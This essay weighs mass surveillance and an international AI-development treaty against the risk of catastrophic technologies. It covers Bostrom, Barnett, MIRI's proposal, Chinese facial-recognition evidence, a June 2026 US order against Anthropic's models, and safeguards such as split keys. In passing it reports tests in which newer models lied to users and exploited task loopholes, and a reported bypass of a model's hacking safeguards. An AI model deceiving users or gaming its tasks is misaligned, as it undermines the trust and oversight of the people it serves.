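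Bostrom illustrates such policing with a hypothetical "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, where AI looks for suspicious activity. If the AI finds any, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer through the device or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both people and software monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. At that price, monitoring today's population would cost about $1.2 trillion a year.

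Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government, and leaves open whether a black ball exists. He treats the possibility of one as a reason in favour of both, which becomes stronger the more likely the danger is. He also gives reasons against them: despots could resist any rebellion, citizens could become timid and conventional, and a bad ideology could capture a world government and end political progress everywhere. He would start with narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories.

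Bostrom suggests that governments could build the full monitoring system in advance and leave it mostly idle, because instructions for a dangerous technology might spread within days. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building the system is a risk even if nobody intends to activate it fully.

### Objections to the premises

Nobody knows whether a technology like this is possible. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a roughly opposite "Friendly World Hypothesis", in which such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear. Nielsen takes both possibilities seriously and sees a range of positions between them.

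Nielsen also points out that the danger of a discovery depends on people's defences as well as on physics. Whether a germ can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems cope with it, so faster vaccines could make the same germ less dangerous without anyone monitoring individuals. Bostrom could reply that a discovery is only a true black ball if defences can't stop it in time. That is correct by definition, but it means fewer discoveries count as black balls.

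In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes additions to Bostrom's framework. One is to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can steer research away from the worst ones instead of policing everyone afterwards. This would affect far fewer people, but somebody would still have to monitor the scientists, as the research ban in MIRI's draft treaty shows.

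Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates people who want to destroy the world, so a surveillance state could create the attackers it is looking for. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and Bostrom's estimate implies that the effect would be modest. If halving the number of attackers cuts the risk by 5–10%, doubling the number should add only about as much. The same estimate implies that Ćirković's remedy, turning people away from totalitarian ideas, would also achieve little.

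I find a different gap more troubling for Bostrom's argument.

Bostrom's argument shows that a sufficiently powerful government could prevent the catastrophe, but not that it would. He concedes that stronger control at home may have made wars between states worse in the past. A government that could watch everyone might build the dangerous weapon itself.

### Would enforcing an AI pause lead to tyranny?

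The debate over pausing AI includes a more practical version of the same dispute. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that a long pause would probably need a world government and plausibly a global police state. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke an AI pause could gain far more than a tax haven does.

Enforcement would also get harder every year. If a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary hardware progress would bring the price back down. To stop progress in training methods, authorities would have to police what people publish. Barnett adds that a police state could damage a society long after the pause ended, and that temporary bans tend to last. For example, Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a complete phase-out.

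Barnett is unsure about short pauses and would accept even a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. Barnett's objection is therefore to building such a state on the evidence available in 2023.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI reply that their proposed agreement carries some risk of tyranny, but less than the current course. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and little would stop them from keeping that power permanently. The agreement would give the world time to set up better institutions first. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some research.

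The reply is strongest against people who see the present as a safe default. It is a weaker defence of the agreement, because it rests on a comparison with an almost unregulated race and omits shorter pauses and domestic rules. Governments' existing surveillance powers are also evidence only that they can obtain such powers, which doesn't establish that they use them well.

Barnett's case also has weaknesses. In 2023 Barnett could point to GPT-4's good behaviour and the lack of evidence from real systems. By November 2025 Scher and colleagues could cite tests in which newer models lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks. A pause also wouldn't need a police state at the start, when a forbidden training run takes hundreds of expensive chips. The danger of a police state grows as the number of chips needed falls. MIRI proposes restricting research to slow that decline, which is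 the kind of control over publishing that Barnett fears.

Much of the disagreement is about probabilities. Suppose someone considers permanent tyranny half as bad as an AI catastrophe. An agreement that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4% is then worth having if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 12 percentage points. If it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the limit is 2 points. MIRI's researchers think the agreement would lower the risk of tyranny, which would mean there is no trade-off.

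*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes a middle position. It argues that a wiser civilisation would probably hold AI back considerably, but that it is hard to know whether real governments can do this together, or whether they should.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The government had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militia members, but some of the militia had refused to turn up, and local leaders decided not to use force.

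AI reduces the number of people whose cooperation a government needs. Suppose each person involved in an abusive order has an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If the order needs 100 people, the chance that all of them obey is 0.6%. If it needs ten, the chance is 60%, and if it needs three, 86%. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence each other and governments can replace those who refuse, but an order that needs fewer people is almost certainly less likely to be stopped by a refusal.

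Bostrom's freedom tag would need few officers for the number of people it monitored. If the software flagged one person in a thousand each day and each case took ten minutes to review, about 173,000 officers working eight-hour days could cover the whole world. That is one officer for about every 48,000 people. The East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for some 16 million people, or one for about every 180.

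AI agents could in principle refuse orders as well. But whoever controls their training decides what they refuse, so they may not be an independent check.

AI also makes *function creep* easier. This is the use of a monitoring system for purposes other than the one that justified it. People once had to go through old records themselves, but software can now search years of them for a new kind of suspect in an afternoon.

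Data that a government collects for one purpose can later be used for another. In 2020 Singapore's ministers said that the country's Covid app, TraceTogether, would collect data only for tracing infections. In January 2021 the government told parliament that the police could also use the data for criminal investigations. After public anger, a new law limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. The European Union created its fingerprint database for asylum seekers to decide which country should handle each claim, then opened it to police in 2015.

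Function creep is hard to resist because each new use can sound reasonable. If a treaty body held job logs from every large data centre, governments investigating terrorism, tax evasion or child abuse would soon ask to see them. The body would look callous if it refused, but granting these requests would turn the logs into a general police database.

A few states and firms own the equipment that global monitoring needs. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a US government programme that supplied satellite images from the American company Maxar. It restored access about a week later. A country that relies on another's satellites to check a treaty may lose access to its evidence during a dispute between them.

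### Surveillance and protest in China

The best evidence on AI and repression comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combines records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest with almost three million government contracts. After unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras.

The facial recognition purchases probably suppressed some unrest. The economists tested this using weather, which local officials could not influence. Protests are normally more common in good weather, but the increase was smaller in places that had already bought more of the technology. Those places may also have improved their policing in other ways, however. The unrest data came from news reports, so part of the effect could also reflect protests that journalists missed.

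Firms that won the contracts also went on to produce more software, including products for commercial customers. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later paper by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition, particularly in years of domestic unrest. It found no similar pattern in AI imports from the United States. A treaty that paid companies to develop monitoring software could likewise create products that governments buy for other purposes.

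People can still protest under surveillance. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of them within weeks. Police reportedly used phone data and facial recognition to find participants afterwards. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, has recorded thousands of smaller protests in China since then, many of them over unpaid wages or unfinished homes. Surveillance may be better at preventing organised opposition than at stopping people with an urgent local grievance.

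### The American order of June 2026

A government that controls an essential company can exercise a great deal of power without watching anyone. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

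Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Officials apparently believed that someone had bypassed the safeguards that blocked access to the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had sought to keep the military from using them for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Some observers therefore saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought the company had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Without published reasons for the order, outsiders had no good way to judge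 which view was right.

The order's legal basis was thin. One of the two provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to regulate such access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department often sends private letters about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad.

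On 26 June a second letter let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Meanwhile, a customer with employees in Canada had sued. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards, but Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

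The government has since moved towards a regular process, though not a public one. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that an executive order of 2 June had told security agencies to design a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary system for checking new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says the administration reportedly completed the system in August but didn't publish it.

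The order had some merit. It took effect within hours, and officials reversed it in less than three weeks. If the danger had been as serious as they feared, waiting for a hearing could have been a serious mistake. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a fair and transparent process set by law. But the company was not given a detailed charge or an independent decision, and its customers abroad had even less say. A treaty body that could switch off models or chips would have the same power over many more companies.

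### Safeguards and their record

Bostrom and MIRI's researchers both mention safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to approve each use of a system, but say little about how well these safeguards work. Governments and other organisations have tried most of them.

The most technical safeguard is to divide control of the keys that unlock the data. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, has done this since 2010 with the master key that protects the internet's address book. At each of its two secure sites, at least three of seven volunteers from around the world must take part before anyone can use the key. Suppose a monitoring system has five keyholders, each of whom would approve 10% of improper requests and 90% of proper ones.

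| Approvals needed | Improper requests that succeed | Proper requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree looks like a good compromise, but only if they decide independently. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let police decrypt phone calls with a key split between two agencies. Both agencies belonged to the same government, so the split offered little protection against that government, and the plan failed.

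A joint secretariat gives rival countries a shared staff. Since 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which both once had secret nuclear programmes, have run a joint agency in which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. It has lasted through many changes of government. But its inspectors monitor nuclear material, so its success is little evidence of how a joint staff would handle files on private citizens.

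Narrow mandates work best when the equipment enforces them. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty limited aircraft cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, and all members could inspect the cameras and obtain copies of the pictures. A mandate that is only written down is easier to widen, as happened in Singapore. Widening can also do good, and few people would object that the network that detects nuclear tests now sends data to tsunami warning centres. A sensible rule would therefore allow new uses, but only after a public decision by people other than those who want the data.

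Deletion, an expiry date and outside oversight helped end one American surveillance programme. A 2015 law let the National Security Agency obtain phone records linked to suspects. In 2017 the agency collected 534 million records under orders covering 40 targets. It later found that it had received records it had no right to, and in 2018 it began deleting everything it had collected under the law. It shut down the programme, whose legal authority expired in March 2020. An independent oversight board reported that the programme had cost $100 million and had given the FBI new information only twice.

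This is encouraging, but the agency had already decided that the programme wasn't worth keeping. Expiry dates have done less to stop surveillance that agencies value. When 16 powers in the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, were due to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent. It renewed another major programme, which collects foreigners' communications from American companies, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An expiry date forces a debate, but the people who run the system usually know the most about it and can warn of disaster if it ends.

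Another weakness of deletion is that inspectors can check that a particular computer is empty, but not that nobody copied the data. It is therefore safest for the system not to collect the data at all.

Courts can help people who have no diplomatic influence, although secrecy limits what courts can do. Between 1979 and 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved nearly 34,000 applications and refused 11. These figures overstate how easily the court approved applications, because judges made the government change some of them first. Still, the court usually hears only from the government.

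International bodies are hard to sue because they generally have legal immunity. In October 2001 the UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected terrorist financiers, which froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European measure that applied the freeze to him, because he had not been able to see or answer the evidence. The UN then created an independent ombudsperson to review such cases, and removed Kadi in 2012. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it now comes off the list unless every member of the responsible committee agrees to keep it or the Security Council decides otherwise. An AI treaty could include a similar review process from the start, so that nobody has to wait eleven years for a remedy as Kadi did.

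The monitors also need oversight. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had access to secret files and published some unwelcome findings. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to function fully. An overseer's independence depends on its appointment rules and budget, so a treaty should not let the governments under review control either.

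### What a council of two would mean for everyone else

In MIRI's draft, the United States and China are the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement. About four-fifths of the world's people live in other countries. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join, but they want changes to require approval from as few as possible so that the rules can keep up with technology. Countries that hesitate to join would get offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and could face sanctions if they still didn't join.

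There are good reasons to keep the council small. The agreement can't work unless the two leading AI powers trust it, and one country can easily block a large group, as happened in negotiations on biological weapons. Countries without a vote would also benefit if the agreement prevented a catastrophe.

If the United States and China split the keys to the monitoring system, other countries' main protection would be disagreement between the two. If either wanted to misuse the system against a third country, the other might refuse. But the two share some interests, including keeping other countries from catching up in AI. They could also agree to ignore each other's abuses at home, in which case splitting the keys would not protect dissidents in either country.

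The nuclear non-proliferation treaty also treats countries unequally, since it recognises only five states as nuclear powers. Nearly every other country joined anyway, partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. But those countries can withdraw with three months' notice, and the IAEA's board has 35 members rather than two. A country that depended on American or Chinese chips could lose most of its computing if it left an AI agreement.

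One compromise would let the two powers set the cap and inspect each other, but require approval from a group of other countries before anyone searched the data for a new purpose, kept it longer or punished a person abroad. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could demand this because the agreement needs their chip industries. Taiwan has even more leverage, but China probably wouldn't accept it as a member. These governments would have to bargain before the monitoring began, because they would have much less to offer once the council knew where every chip was.
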